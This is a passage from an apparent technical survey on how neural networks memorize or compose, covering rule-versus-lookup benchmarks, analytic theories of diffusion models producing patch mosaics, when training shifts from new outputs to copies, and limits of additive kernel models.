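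The score depends on the size of the table the program relies on, counting every input letter and output cell in it. A program that uses the rule needs eight entries, one for each value of each letter, and each entry links one letter to four cells, for a size of 8 × (1 + 4) = 40. A program that lists the examples needs 16 entries of four letters and 16 cells, for a size of 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. Each wrong answer adds 20, the size of a separate entry for that example. The score runs from 0 at size 320 to 100 at size 40, so a program that lists every example scores 0 even though it gets every grid right.

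OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.7 when each letter controlled one row of the grid, 27.3 when each controlled a column, and 0.7 when each controlled four random cells. Its programs for the random version still made almost no mistakes, but their average size was 318, so it was nearly always listing the examples. None of the 11 models, most released between late 2024 and early 2025, scored above 10 on the random version.

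This is an unusually direct way to tell a rule from a lookup table, but it measures the program a model writes, which may differ from how the model would work out an answer itself. A model might also list the examples because a list is certain to be correct. Programs that build a grid row by row are common, so pretraining may partly explain the high scores for rows, even though the test has no held-out examples to leak.

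Another approach is to allow some familiar test cases but separate the ones that memory alone could solve from the rest. Suppose a lookup table could solve 70 of 100 test cases and a model solves 80. The model might have solved all 30 cases that the lookup table couldn't, or only 10 of them. The overall score is the same either way, so this approach reports a separate score for each group.

Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, did something similar for networks that recognize the attributes of objects in images. They graded test images by how many attributes each could share with its nearest training image, while keeping the amount and variety of training data fixed. Across more than 5,000 trained models, accuracy generally rose with the number of shared attributes.

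The number of attributes in a withheld combination also limits what a high score can show. Suppose a network stores "small cube" as a single piece. It can still recognize a small blue cube if it has seen small cubes in other colours. Only a test that withholds every small cube from training would reveal that the network hadn't learned size and shape separately. Checking which combinations were missing from training requires a complete record of the training data, which few outsiders have for the largest language models.

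## How image generators recombine parts

A benchmark score measures how often a model handles new combinations, but reveals little about how. Researchers can study small image generators more closely because they know every training picture and, for some networks, have found equations that predict what the network will draw. These equations start from the fact that a diffusion model would only copy its training pictures if it did its training task perfectly.

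### Why a perfect diffusion model would copy

During training, a diffusion model receives a picture with noise added and estimates the original. Several training pictures could have produced the same noisy image, so the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is an average of all the training pictures, each weighted by the probability that it produced the noisy image. Kamb and Ganguli (2025) explain in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* why a model that follows this estimate generates a copy of a training picture.

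Let *x* be the noisy image, σ the size of the noise and *y* a training picture. The weight of *y* is proportional to

exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖*x* − *y*‖² is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. Dividing by the total for all training pictures makes the weights add up to 1. (Real models also shrink each picture slightly as they add noise, which makes no difference to the argument.)

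To generate an image, the model computes the weighted average, moves the noisy image a little towards it, lowers the noise level and repeats. The score function gives the direction of this move, which is the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable. The ideal score function uses exactly these weights.

Suppose there are only two training pictures, one all black (every pixel 0) and one all white (every pixel 1), and the noisy image has an average brightness of 0.6. The table shows the weight of the white picture for images of different sizes.

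| Pixels in the image | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 60% | 92% |
| 9 | 71% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

As the noise falls, the white picture's weight rises, and it would rise even if the brightness stayed at 0.6. Each step also brightens the image by moving it towards the white picture, which increases that picture's weight further and strengthens the pull towards it. By the end, the white picture has all the weight and the image is an exact copy of it.

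One training picture comes to dominate sooner when images have more pixels, because each pixel adds a little evidence about which picture the image came from. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so this usually happens early on. A diffusion model can therefore produce something new only if it fails to learn the ideal score function, and the question is what kind of failure leads to sensible new pictures.

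### Locality and equivariance

Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Two properties of this design stop a network from learning the ideal score function. The first is locality, meaning that the update to a pixel depends only on a patch of the image around it. The second is translation equivariance, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so the network treats a patch the same way wherever it occurs.

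Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best score function a model could learn under each constraint. With equivariance alone, the model can produce only training images shifted up, down or sideways. Locality has a much larger effect. The formula for the weights stays the same, but each pixel gets its own set, based only on the patch around it. One corner of the image can then move towards one training image while the opposite corner moves towards another.

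The resulting generator is called a local score machine. It needs only the training pictures and the formula, not a neural network. With locality alone, a patch in the top left corner can move only towards patches from the top left corners of training pictures. Adding equivariance lets the patch move towards training patches from any position.

In the finished image, the patch around each pixel has a closest match among the training patches, and the pixel has exactly the same value as the centre of that match. Kamb and Ganguli call such an image a locally consistent patch mosaic. Its patches can come from many training images, but they have to fit together because neighbouring patches overlap.

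In practice, most convolutional networks surround the image with a border of zeros. The border gives the network some information about position, because a patch that contains part of it must be near an edge. Kamb and Ganguli therefore also derived a version in which edge patches match only edge patches, and corner patches only corner patches.

### Counting the mosaics

The black and white pictures show that even a tiny training set can allow many mosaics. Every 3 by 3 pixel patch in the training set is entirely black or entirely white, so the rule requires each pixel in a mosaic to be black or white and to match the majority of the nine pixels in its patch.

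In an image made only of vertical stripes, with the left and right edges treated as joined, a stripe satisfies the rule if it is at least two pixels wide. A one-pixel stripe breaks the rule because only three of the nine pixels in the 3×3 patch centred on any of its pixels share its colour. In an image six pixels wide, the black stripe can be two, three or four pixels wide and can start in any of six columns. That gives 18 mosaics, none of which is a training picture.

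Even counting only vertical stripes, the number of new mosaics grows quickly with the width of the image, from 120 at ten pixels to about 4.9 million at 32. A model with the ideal score function would produce only two different images at any size.

### How well the theory predicts real networks

Kamb and Ganguli trained two common kinds of convolutional network, ResNets and U-Nets, on small pictures of digits, clothing, everyday objects and faces. They gave each network and the local score machine the same starting noise and compared the results image by image. The theory has one adjustable quantity, the patch size at each stage of generation, which they set to match the trained network. The patches start large and shrink as the noise falls, so the broad layout forms before the details.

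They measured the match by *r*², the share of the variation in the network's pixel values that the prediction accounts for. For the best-matching network on each dataset, the median was between 0.94 and 0.96. Their breakdown by network gives medians from 0.89 to 0.96. The predictions are for individual new images, a much stricter test than predicting how often a network copies.

The theory also reproduced some of the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on clothing sometimes drew trousers with three legs or shirts with three arms, and the local score machine often drew the same extra limb from the same noise. Late in generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the image cannot affect whether a leg forms in another, and the total number of legs can come out wrong.

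Many diffusion models also use self-attention, which lets every part of an image affect every other part. This violates the theory's assumption of locality, but the theory still partly predicted the output of such a model. On 100 images from a U-Net with attention, its predictions had a median *r*² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal score function. In the largest group of results, the network seemed to turn the mosaic into a recognizable object, for example by sharpening a shape in the foreground and smoothing the background. In other cases, the network's image was as incoherent as the mosaic, or was coherent but looked little like it.

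The match is closer early in training. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) compared local models with U-Nets that use attention and with diffusion transformers, which rely on attention throughout. The median *r*² peaked at roughly 0.85 to 0.93 after 10 to 30 passes through the training data, then slowly declined. These networks may therefore begin by producing something like a patch mosaic and later learn to use more distant parts of the image.

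Hunt and colleagues also worked out when restricting a model to patches prevents copying. Picking one picture out of 50,000 takes log₂(50,000), or about 15.6, bits of information. The model gives nearly all the weight to one training picture if a noisy patch carries more information than that about the picture it came from, and otherwise spreads the weight over many. Larger patches and less noise make copying more likely, so the patches have to shrink as the noise falls. More training data makes copying less likely.

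### What a good match does not show

A high *r*² doesn't prove that a network joins patches. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) repeated the comparison with a stronger network and several other prediction methods. One was the Wiener filter, a classical method for removing noise. It uses only the average training image and the correlations between pixels, so it has no patches or individual training images to look up.

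| Method of prediction | *r*², small photographs | *r*², human faces | *r*², animal faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another trained network | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Wiener filter | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Local score machine | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Ideal score function | −0.14 | 0.06 | −0.23 |

The Wiener filter matched or beat the local score machine on all three datasets. Adding equivariance raised the machine's result on the small photographs to 0.66, still below the filter's. A negative *r*² means the prediction was worse than a flat image of the right average brightness. Much of *r*² probably reflects the broad arrangement of light and colour, which a method can get right without any information about objects. Some other patch-based methods had a smaller average error than the filter, and Niedoba and colleagues found that images from patch methods looked more like the network's. But even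 their best version reached only 0.76 on the small photographs, compared with 0.93 for another network.

Locality doesn't fully explain new images either. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained several U-Nets on the same 1,000 portraits and varied the number of pooling layers, which shrink the image inside the network so that later layers can cover a larger area of it. The standard network, which has three pooling layers, produced fairly realistic new faces. The network with four mostly copied training portraits, and the one with two produced badly distorted faces.

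That much fits the theory, since a larger area makes it easier to identify a single training picture. But when Levine and Weiss also tried keeping the three pooling layers and reducing the network's capacity in other ways, the faces became blurry. They argue that a diffusion model succeeds only if the biases of its design suit the data. The local score machine therefore seems to explain small convolutional networks well and larger ones only partly.

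### Is a mosaic a copy?

Whether a patch mosaic counts as memorization or composition depends on whether you judge individual patches or the whole image. The local score machine handles each patch purely by lookup, finding the nearest training patch and using the value at its centre. The resulting image can still be new as a whole, and a nearest-neighbour check on whole images would usually classify it as new.

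Looking up patches doesn't necessarily involve memorizing a particular picture. A patch of plain blue sky could come from thousands of photographs, while a patch containing an artist's signature might come from only one. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* uses the machine's patch weights to trace each region of a generated image to the training patches it most resembles. This is more informative than naming one similar picture, but it still measures only resemblance, which the removal experiments showed can be a poor guide to influence.

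The mosaic is also compositional, but its rule for joining patches is very weak. It requires only that overlapping patches agree, so it doesn't ensure that trousers have two legs. A grammar is much stronger, because its rules can link words at opposite ends of a sentence.

A mosaic also can't easily separate attributes that occupy the same pixels. By combining patches, the generator trained on blue crosses and red rings could place part of a blue cross beside part of a red ring. But to draw a blue ring, it would need patches with curved blue lines, which its training drawings don't contain. Very small patches might get around this, since a short piece of a curve is almost straight, but then nothing would make the pieces close into a ring. If a network does draw the blue ring, it has probably learned something about colour and shape that a mosaic of training patches lacks.

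### How much variety a model needs

Researchers counted new combinations of attributes in the output of image generators before diffusion models became common. In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) asked whether a model trained on red spheres, yellow spheres and red cubes would produce yellow cubes. They tested generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders.

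In one experiment, each picture showed a coloured disc with one of five sizes, nine horizontal positions, nine vertical positions and five proportions of red, for 2,025 possible combinations. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 10 to 400 of these and counted the combinations in the output. With 10 to 20 training combinations, the models reproduced those combinations almost exactly and added hardly any others. With about 100, they still produced nearly all the training combinations but also many new ones.

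This depended on the variety of combinations. Making the network eight times larger had almost no effect, and neither did halving or doubling the number of pictures. The coloured-shape experiments by Sethi and colleagues suggest the same for diffusion models.

These older models didn't take requests, so a new combination couldn't be judged by whether it matched one. It could still be a mistake if the object really comes in only one colour. Some of the novelty also came from blending known values rather than recombining them. Models trained on discs that were 30% or 40% red most often produced discs that were about 35% red, a value they couldn't have copied because it appeared in none of the training pictures.

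In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested diffusion models that respond to requests. Each request specified one of ten values for each of two attributes, giving a ten-by-ten grid of 100 combinations. They held out whole diagonals from training. Each diagonal contains every value of both attributes exactly once, so the researchers could remove up to 80 combinations while keeping every value in the training data.

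Accuracy on held-out combinations fell as more combinations were left out of training, and larger training sets only partly made up for this. The models were most accurate at giving a sphere and a cube the right colours. Combining a colour with a number of objects was harder, and combining a colour with a position relative to another object was hardest. A wrong colour was usually similar to the right one, and a wrong count was usually off by one, but wrong positions followed no clear pattern. When prompted for two kinds of object that had never appeared together in training, the models often drew only one.

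A separate counting test shows why accuracy on familiar requests can mislead. Models trained on 2,000 pictures drew the requested number of objects almost perfectly, largely because they were copying. Models trained on 10,000 or 50,000 pictures could no longer memorize everything but hadn't learned to count, and accuracy fell sharply before recovering at 100,000. These networks had only about 90 million parameters, so the amounts of data would differ for commercial systems.

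### More objects than in training

Another way to test composition is to ask for more objects than any training picture contained. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) trained models on computer-generated scenes with one to three simple objects, then asked for objects at up to ten locations and checked whether one appeared at each.

The models had the same basic design and training pictures but received the locations in different forms. One received a grid over the image with every object's cell marked. Another received the same kind of grid with only one randomly chosen object marked. A third received a list of coordinates. The table gives the largest number of objects that each model could sometimes draw correctly, provided it could also sometimes draw every smaller number correctly.

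| Objects in training pictures | Grid, all marked | Grid, one marked | List of coordinates | Grid, one marked, locality enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 to 5 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

The successful model was also local in that its updates to a pixel early in generation, when the layout forms, depended mainly on nearby marks. The unsuccessful models either failed to respond to nearby marks or also responded to distant ones. Across a wider range of models, those with more local responses could generally handle more additional objects.

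To test whether locality was the cause, Bradley took the model that had seen only one mark per picture and rebuilt it so that distant marks could not affect a pixel. With the same pictures and marks, its limit rose from two objects to nine. The same change raised the limit of the model with the list from three to nine. These results are unusually direct evidence about a mechanism, although succeeding "sometimes" is a weak standard and the objects in these scenes are nearly independent of each other.

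This explanation is harder to apply to requests in words. In "a watercolour of a cat", the style affects every pixel, so no region of the image belongs to "watercolour" alone. Bradley suggests that a model might instead keep such concepts apart in its internal representation. Bradley looked for this in SDXL, a widely used image generator. Concepts of the same kind, such as two animals, had more similar representations (average similarity 0.41 to 0.47) than concepts of different kinds, such as an animal and an art style (0.27 to 0.33).

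That is only weak evidence of separate parts. The ratio between the two figures was 1.4 to 1.6 inside the network, but it was already 1.42 when Bradley compared effects on raw pixels. SDXL also rarely succeeded when asked to put three different animals on the left, in the middle and on the right of the picture. However, a model trained on a known collection of photographs produced a cow jumping over a candlestick, a combination that was definitely not in its training data.

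### Separate inputs are not enough

The model with the list failed even though it received every coordinate it needed. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of failure in a much simpler task. A network received a horizontal coordinate *x* and a vertical coordinate *y* through separate inputs, and had to draw a blurry dot at that point. The training pictures included every value of *x* and every value of *y*, but no dots in a square region at the centre.

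When asked for a dot in the square, the networks drew several dots in the wrong places. Suppose the request is (5, 5), and training included dots at (5, 1), (5, 9), (1, 5) and (9, 5). The network draws something like all four at once. In effect, it overlays the stored pictures that match the requested *x* or the requested *y*, when the task calls for a dot that matches both. A network that had learned what each coordinate means could easily draw that dot.

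This result is useful because it falls between memorization and compositional generalization. The network responded to each coordinate separately and produced a new output, which a nearest-neighbour check might not flag, but it did so by combining whole training examples. Liang and colleagues traced the problem through the network's layers and found that the coordinates, which were perfectly separate at the input, became increasingly mixed toward the output.

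Two methods made the networks compose. One gave each value of *x* and *y* its own internal image, the same size as the output, and penalized complicated internal images during training. Many of these images then became stripes, vertical for values of *x* and horizontal for values of *y*. The dot belongs where the two stripes cross.

The other method was to put stripes in the training data. Networks trained only on pictures of single stripes could draw two stripes crossing at a held-out point, although no training picture showed stripes crossing. After the researchers added some dots from outside the held-out region, the networks drew a proper dot inside it.

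The second method also needed far less data. For images *N* pixels wide, the number of training pictures required for 90% accuracy grew roughly as *N*³ with dots alone, so doubling the width meant about eight times as many pictures. A mix of 2*N* stripes and about 7*N* dots was also enough, so doubling the width only doubled the number of pictures. For an image 30 pixels wide, that would be 60 stripes and about 210 dots.

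Both methods led the network to represent each coordinate as a pattern in the same space as the picture. This may also be why Bradley's grid worked better than the list, since a grid already has the layout of the image. But the dots are a toy problem, and Liang and colleagues don't claim their methods would work everywhere. It's unclear what pattern would correspond to a style like "watercolour" in the way a stripe corresponds to a coordinate.

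### Continuous outputs and complete descriptions

The training objective can matter as well as the input. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* compares a diffusion transformer with MaskGIT, which fills in missing parts of an image by choosing from a fixed set of codes. In one test, both models trained on portraits showing four of the eight possible combinations of gender, hair colour and smile. The diffusion transformer was much better at producing the missing combinations, even when they differed from every training combination in at least two attributes.

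The two models differ in several ways, so the researchers used intermediate designs to change one feature at a time. Neither the method of compressing images nor training the model to fill in missing parts made much difference. The large improvement came from having the model predict continuous values instead of choosing among codes. Then switching to a diffusion objective added comparatively little.

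Exact and complete descriptions in training also helped. The diffusion transformer recombined attributes less reliably when its training descriptions gave a rough category such as "red" instead of the exact shade. When the researchers randomly left out each attribute 10% of the time, the model failed completely on some new combinations, even though the test requests specified every attribute. It did worst when the training descriptions were both rough and incomplete. Web captions are usually both, so models trained on them may have the same problem.

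The researchers gave MaskGIT an additional task, predicting continuous internal representations of the hidden parts of an image. This improved its results, though the 2026 version of *What Drives Compositional Generalization?* describes the recovery as only partial. The paper also mentions preliminary evidence that continuous objectives help language models, which normally predict discrete tokens. But a discrete objective doesn't always prevent composition, since the language model that Yuan and colleagues taught to combine string functions predicted tokens throughout.

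## When training produces copies and when it produces composition

A diffusion model can draw new pictures at one point in its training and copy its training pictures later. Even very large models produce new pictures if their training stops early enough. A common view had been that only models too small to store their training set could do this, because a model that learned the ideal score function would only make copies.

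### New pictures first, copies later

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained diffusion models with about 500 million parameters on sets of 2,048 to 16,384 small photographs. At regular intervals, they measured each model's error on photographs from inside and outside its training set. They also generated 32,768 images and counted those with a *d*₁/*d*₂ ratio below 1/3 as copies.

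At first, the error fell on both the training photographs and the outside photographs. Later, it rose on the outside photographs while still falling on the training photographs, and the models began to copy. By the end, the share of generated images that were copies ranged from 1% for the largest training set to 100% for the smaller ones. The number of training steps before copying began was roughly proportional to the number of training photographs. The same rule held for a diffusion language model trained on 64 to 1,024 short passages.

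*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) found the same rule for portraits. It also found that the training time a model needs to produce good images doesn't depend on the size of the training set. One network in the paper took about 100,000 steps to draw good faces and began copying after about 300 steps per training image. At that rate, copying would begin after about 300,000 steps with 1,000 portraits and after about 3 million with 10,000. With fewer than about 330 portraits, the network would start copying before it could draw good faces.

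Larger training sets delayed copying even when both teams used the whole training set at every step, so that after a given number of steps every model had seen each of its pictures equally often. The delay therefore can't be due only to models seeing each picture less often when there are more of them.

Favero and colleagues explain the delay by splitting the ideal score function into a smooth part, which would be much the same for any large sample of similar pictures, and a sharp local pull towards each training picture. With *P* pictures, each pull accounts for about 1/*P* of what the model trains on, so doubling the number of pictures roughly doubles the time needed to learn each pull. They proved a version of this for a simplified model, but the evidence for real networks is experimental.

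They also repeated the comparison of two models with no shared training examples, this time throughout training, with 2,048 portraits for each model. Starting from the same noise, the two models generated nearly identical faces until copying began. After that, the faces became less alike as each model's output moved closer to its own training set. The same pair of models can therefore pass this test for copying early in training and fail it later.

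Early stopping means ending training before copying begins. For the model trained on 16,384 photographs, this gave no copies by the ratio test and the best score on FID, a standard measure of how well generated images match real ones in quality and variety. The right time to stop depends on the network as well as the data. In the experiments by Bonnaire and colleagues, doubling a network's width roughly halved both the training time needed for good images and the time before copying began. They also argue that copying never begins if the training set is large enough for the network. The measured onset of copying is an average, so a model might copy pictures in regions with low local coverage sooner than the rest.

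### A grammar with known rules

It's hard to say whether a new photograph is correct, so Favero and colleagues also trained diffusion models on strings from an artificial grammar. In one version, a hidden symbol at the top expands into two symbols, and each of those expands into two more. A third round gives a string of eight. There are 16 symbols at each level, and each hidden symbol has four possible expansions. Building a string takes seven expansions, so there are 16 × 4⁷, or 262,144, valid strings. Only one in 16,384 random strings is valid, so a model can't produce many of them by luck.

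Earlier work had shown that learning the rules up to level *ℓ* takes about *v* × *m*^(*ℓ*+1) training strings, where *v* is the number of symbols and *m* the number of expansions. The three levels here therefore take about 256, 1,024 and 4,096 strings. With only 256 training strings, the model produced valid strings only by copying its training strings. With 16,384, about 6% of all valid strings, it first learned to produce new valid strings and only later began to copy.

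A model trained on an intermediate amount of data learns only some of the rules. Favero and colleagues trained one on 1,024 strings from a grammar with five levels and three expansions per symbol. For this grammar, the formula predicts that learning each level, from lowest to highest, takes 144, 432, 1,296, 3,888 and 11,664 strings. The model learned the lower levels but never the top two, so its strings were right locally and wrong as a whole, much like the patch mosaics with three-legged trousers. Late in training, it started to copy valid training strings, which made its output obey the top-level rules too, so an improvement in correctness can be a sign of copying.

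Favero (2025) reports a similar order for photographs in the doctoral thesis *The Physics of Data and Tasks*. As a diffusion model trained, its images matched real ones first in the simple features detected by an image classifier's early layers, and later in the more complex features detected by deeper layers. So stopping training early can prevent copying, but it can't make up for having too little data to learn the rules. A model stopped early with too little data will produce strings that are new but wrong.

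### Models that can only add

Some models can't learn certain kinds of combination, even with plenty of data. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) works out these limits for kernel models. A kernel model computes its output for a new case by adding up contributions from all its training cases, each weighted by its similarity to the new one. Neural networks behave much like kernel models when training hardly changes their internal representations.

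Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two cases depends only on how many parts they share. A red circle is then as similar to a blue circle as it is to a red square. They prove that the output of such a model is always a sum of values, with one value for each part, and each combination of parts, that the new case shares with some training case. For a case with two parts, *a* and *b*, the output is:

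*f*(*a*, *b*) = value of *a* + value of *b* + value of the pair *a*, *b*

The model can fit any training set because the value for each pair can correct whatever error remains after adding the values of its two parts. If a pair never appeared in training, the model has no value for it and can only add the values of the parts.

Suppose the parts are symbols that stand for the numbers from −4 to 4, and the right answer is their sum. A model that has learned the value of each symbol can add "3" and "4" even if it never saw them together in training.

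It isn't enough for equivalence. Suppose A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another, and the model has to output 1 for two items from the same group and 0 otherwise. Training shows that A goes with B and B with C, that D goes with E and E with F, and that the two groups differ. The pairs A–C, D–F, A–F and D–C are held out. Because the model can only add values for these pairs:

*f*(A, C) + *f*(D, F) = *f*(A, F) + *f*(D, C)

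Both sides are the sum of the same four values, so they must be equal. But the left side should be 2, because A–C and D–F are matches, and the right side should be 0, because its two pairs aren't. Moving the cutoff between "same" and "different" doesn't help, because two scores above a cutoff can't have the same sum as two scores below it. So even a model that learns every training pair perfectly can't get all four held-out pairs right.

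The model can learn a similar-looking task, which is comparing items by rank. If A ranks above B and B above C, the model can give each item a value for its rank and compare A with C by subtraction. Both tasks require chaining facts, so a benchmark with only the ranking task would give a misleading picture of what the model can do.

The multiple dots in the experiment by Liang and colleagues look like the result of this kind of addition.

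### Memorization leak

A model may also fail at a task it could solve by adding a value for each symbol. Suppose a kernel model learns addition from every pair that includes a 0, such as 3 + 0 and 0 + 4. It could answer 3 + 0 correctly by giving the symbol "3" a value of 3 and the pair "3 + 0" a value of 0. But the usual training methods favour solutions that spread the answer over everything the model represents, so they assign part of it to the pair.

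How much of an answer the model stores with a specific training pair depends on how strongly it represents each piece. Suppose each symbol gets 40% of the representation and the pair gets 20%. When the model learns that 3 + 0 = 3, it splits the answer 40 to 20, storing 2 with the symbol "3" and 1 with the pair "3, 0". In the same way, it stores 2.67 with the symbol "4". Asked for 3 + 4, a pair it has never seen, the model adds 2 and 2.67 and answers 4.67 instead of 7. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak, because the part of the answer stored with a specific training pair is missing when the pair changes.

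In general, the model's answer is the true sum multiplied by

*m* = *pS* / (1 + (*p* − 2)*S*)

where *S* is the share of the representation for each symbol and *p* is how many of the numbers appear in training with every other number. The table uses *S* = 0.4.

| Numbers paired with every other number in training | *m* | Answer to 3 + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 4.7 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 0.86 | 6.0 |
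| −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 0.91 | 6.4 |

More varied training data reduces the leak because each symbol appears in more pairs. The leak disappears if the model doesn't represent pairs at all (*S* = 0.5), but then it can't learn tasks that depend on pairs. At the other extreme, a very deep network with random weights represents almost only the whole combination, so a model that reads its answers from such a network is effectively a lookup table.

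### Shortcut bias

The other failure happens when something simpler than the rule predicts most of the training answers. To illustrate the task that Lippl and Stachenfeld used, suppose a model sorts cards into left and right piles. When the instruction is "colour", warm cards go left and cool cards go right. When it is "shape", round cards go left and angular cards go right. Training includes every kind of card except the cool, round ones.

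| Card | Instruction "colour" | Instruction "shape" |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, round | Left | Left |
| Warm, angular | Left | Right |
| Cool, angular | Right | Right |
| Cool, round (held out) | Right | Left |

In the training rows, two-thirds of the answers under the "colour" instruction are "left" and two-thirds under "shape" are "right". A model can therefore get two-thirds of its training answers right from the instruction alone and memorize the exceptions. This shortcut gives the wrong answer on every held-out card.

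An additive model could solve the task by giving a value to each pair of instruction and feature, such as "colour, warm". Whether it did so depended on details of its design, and each model got all or none of the held-out cases right. When the researchers left out only four of the nine feature combinations in the held-out group, the shortcut predicted just 9/16 of the training answers, and a much wider range of designs succeeded.

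Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained three types of ordinary image network on versions of both tasks made from pictures of digits or objects. The networks' sums were too close to zero, as the theory predicts, but less so when they trained on more combinations. In the sorting task, all three types did worse than chance when the whole group was missing. The match with the theory is informative because these networks could in principle have learned something other than addition. But the theory covers models whose representations stay fixed, and the researchers didn't test large language models.

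### Remembering a part and reusing it

A memorization leak harms composition because the model stores part of the answer with a whole combination. Storing a single part, however, can help composition. In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) studied parts so rare that each appeared in only one training example.

The networks received three images at a time and had to give the sum of the numbers the images stood for. Most of the images were handwritten digits, but ten were characters from other scripts, each with an assigned value from 0 to 9. Suppose one training example shows a 3, a 5 and an unfamiliar character, with a total of 12. A network that already recognizes the digits can infer that the character is worth 4. If another example shows that a second character is worth 7, the network has enough information to add the two characters,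 although they never appeared in the same example. If the two characters had appeared only together, the network couldn't infer their separate values this way, because the total would determine only their sum.

Zhou and colleagues tested the networks on examples containing two of these characters. They compared networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly with networks trained under strong weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that discourages memorization. The table shows the loss on the new combinations, and a lower loss is better.

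| How the network combines the images | Memorization allowed | Memorization discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Processes each separately, then adds one number per image | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Processes each separately, then uses a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Processes each separately, then uses a small network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixes all three from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Memorization helped a lot, but only in networks that kept the three images apart. The network that mixed them also fitted its training data almost perfectly, but it still failed. The researchers built the separation into the other three networks, so the experiment shows that such a network can reuse a memorized part. It doesn't show that a network will learn to separate parts by itself. The test reused the exact character images from training. In a related experiment where 9 was the rare digit, the test used 9s in new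 handwriting, and the networks that processed images separately again did much better than the one that mixed them.

Strong weight decay may also have harmed the networks in ways unrelated to memory. And if a network learns a part from only one example, and the label is wrong or something else in the example misleads it, every later combination that uses the part will repeat the error.

This extends Feldman's argument about rare examples. Memorizing a rare example can help with similar cases, and it can also supply a part for very different ones. A model that scores high on an extraction test may therefore still be able to compose, depending on whether it memorized reusable parts or whole combinations.

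### Reading the parts inside a network

The networks that mixed their images failed because nothing forced them to keep the parts separate, but other networks learn to do so with enough data. In *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained plain neural networks on tasks that each combined a few functions from a fixed set. Choosing 3 functions out of 16 gives 560 combinations, and choosing 3 out of 32 gives 4,960. So doubling the number of functions creates about nine times as many combinations to memorize, but a network that composes needs only about twice as many neurons, according to a proof in the paper.

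The networks got better at held-out combinations as they trained on more tasks, and the number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Larger networks also did better, although they had more room to memorize. But training had to cover the right combinations. Composition suffered if some functions were missing or rare in training, or if the functions were split into groups that never appeared together. Redhardt and colleagues found the same effects of scale in a grid world where each task combined several reward functions.

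A linear decoder can show what the networks represented. It is a simple formula that predicts the parts of a task from a network's internal activations, and if it predicts them well on held-out tasks, the parts are readable from those activations. In one experiment, the networks received only worked examples of each task and had to infer which functions it combined. A linear decoder could not recover the parts from the examples themselves (*R*² = −0.23), but it recovered them well from the third layer of a network that composed successfully (*R*² = 0.90), so the network had evidently inferred them.

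Across many networks, the more readable the parts were, the better the network composed them. In the most telling cases, the researchers gave a network the list of parts directly. The parts were perfectly readable at the input, but they became harder to read in the deeper layers of networks that failed to compose.

Redhardt and colleagues also tested four image generators on prompts such as "a panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt" and had another AI model judge the results. The generators succeeded more often on the kinds of prompt whose parts were more readable in the generators' activations. Readability accounted for between 49% and 76% of the variation in success across kinds of prompt. However, some kinds of prompt could be harder in other ways that lower both readability and success.

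### Two routes to the same answer

A language model can also give the right answer to a two-step question without any visible sign of the intermediate step. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) asked models for facts such as the birth year of a film's director. For *Cape Fear*, the intermediate step is Martin Scorsese and the answer is 1942. They also asked for the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, so "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then "auténtico".

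They mainly studied a small model, Llama 3 3B, using the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer to show which words the model would favour if it stopped there. If "authentic" ranks highly in the middle layers and "auténtico" in the later ones, the model has probably found the opposite before translating it.

Signs of the intermediate step appeared in nearly every correct answer to the Spanish task. In the film task, the director's name almost never appeared, even when the year was correct. The signs also differed between tasks with the same structure, such as adding 10 to a number and doubling it, and adding 100 and doubling it. Across all the tasks, signs of the intermediate step were only weakly related to accuracy (*r*² = 0.22).

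The route depended more on how the model represented the task. Language models represent words as long lists of numbers. For some tasks, adding roughly the same list to the representation of any question moves it close to that of the answer. The better a single shift fitted a task, the fewer signs the model showed of an intermediate step (*r*² = 0.65). Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model treats such a task as one unit, even if a person would naturally split it in two. Birth years, though, may fit a single shift well just because their representations are similar.

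### A readable part may not be a used part

In the film and Spanish tasks, internal evidence can help show which route the model took, since a correct answer looks the same either way. The route matters for new combinations. A model that finds the director first could use the same step to answer a question about the director's nationality, but one that goes straight from the film to the year might not be able to.

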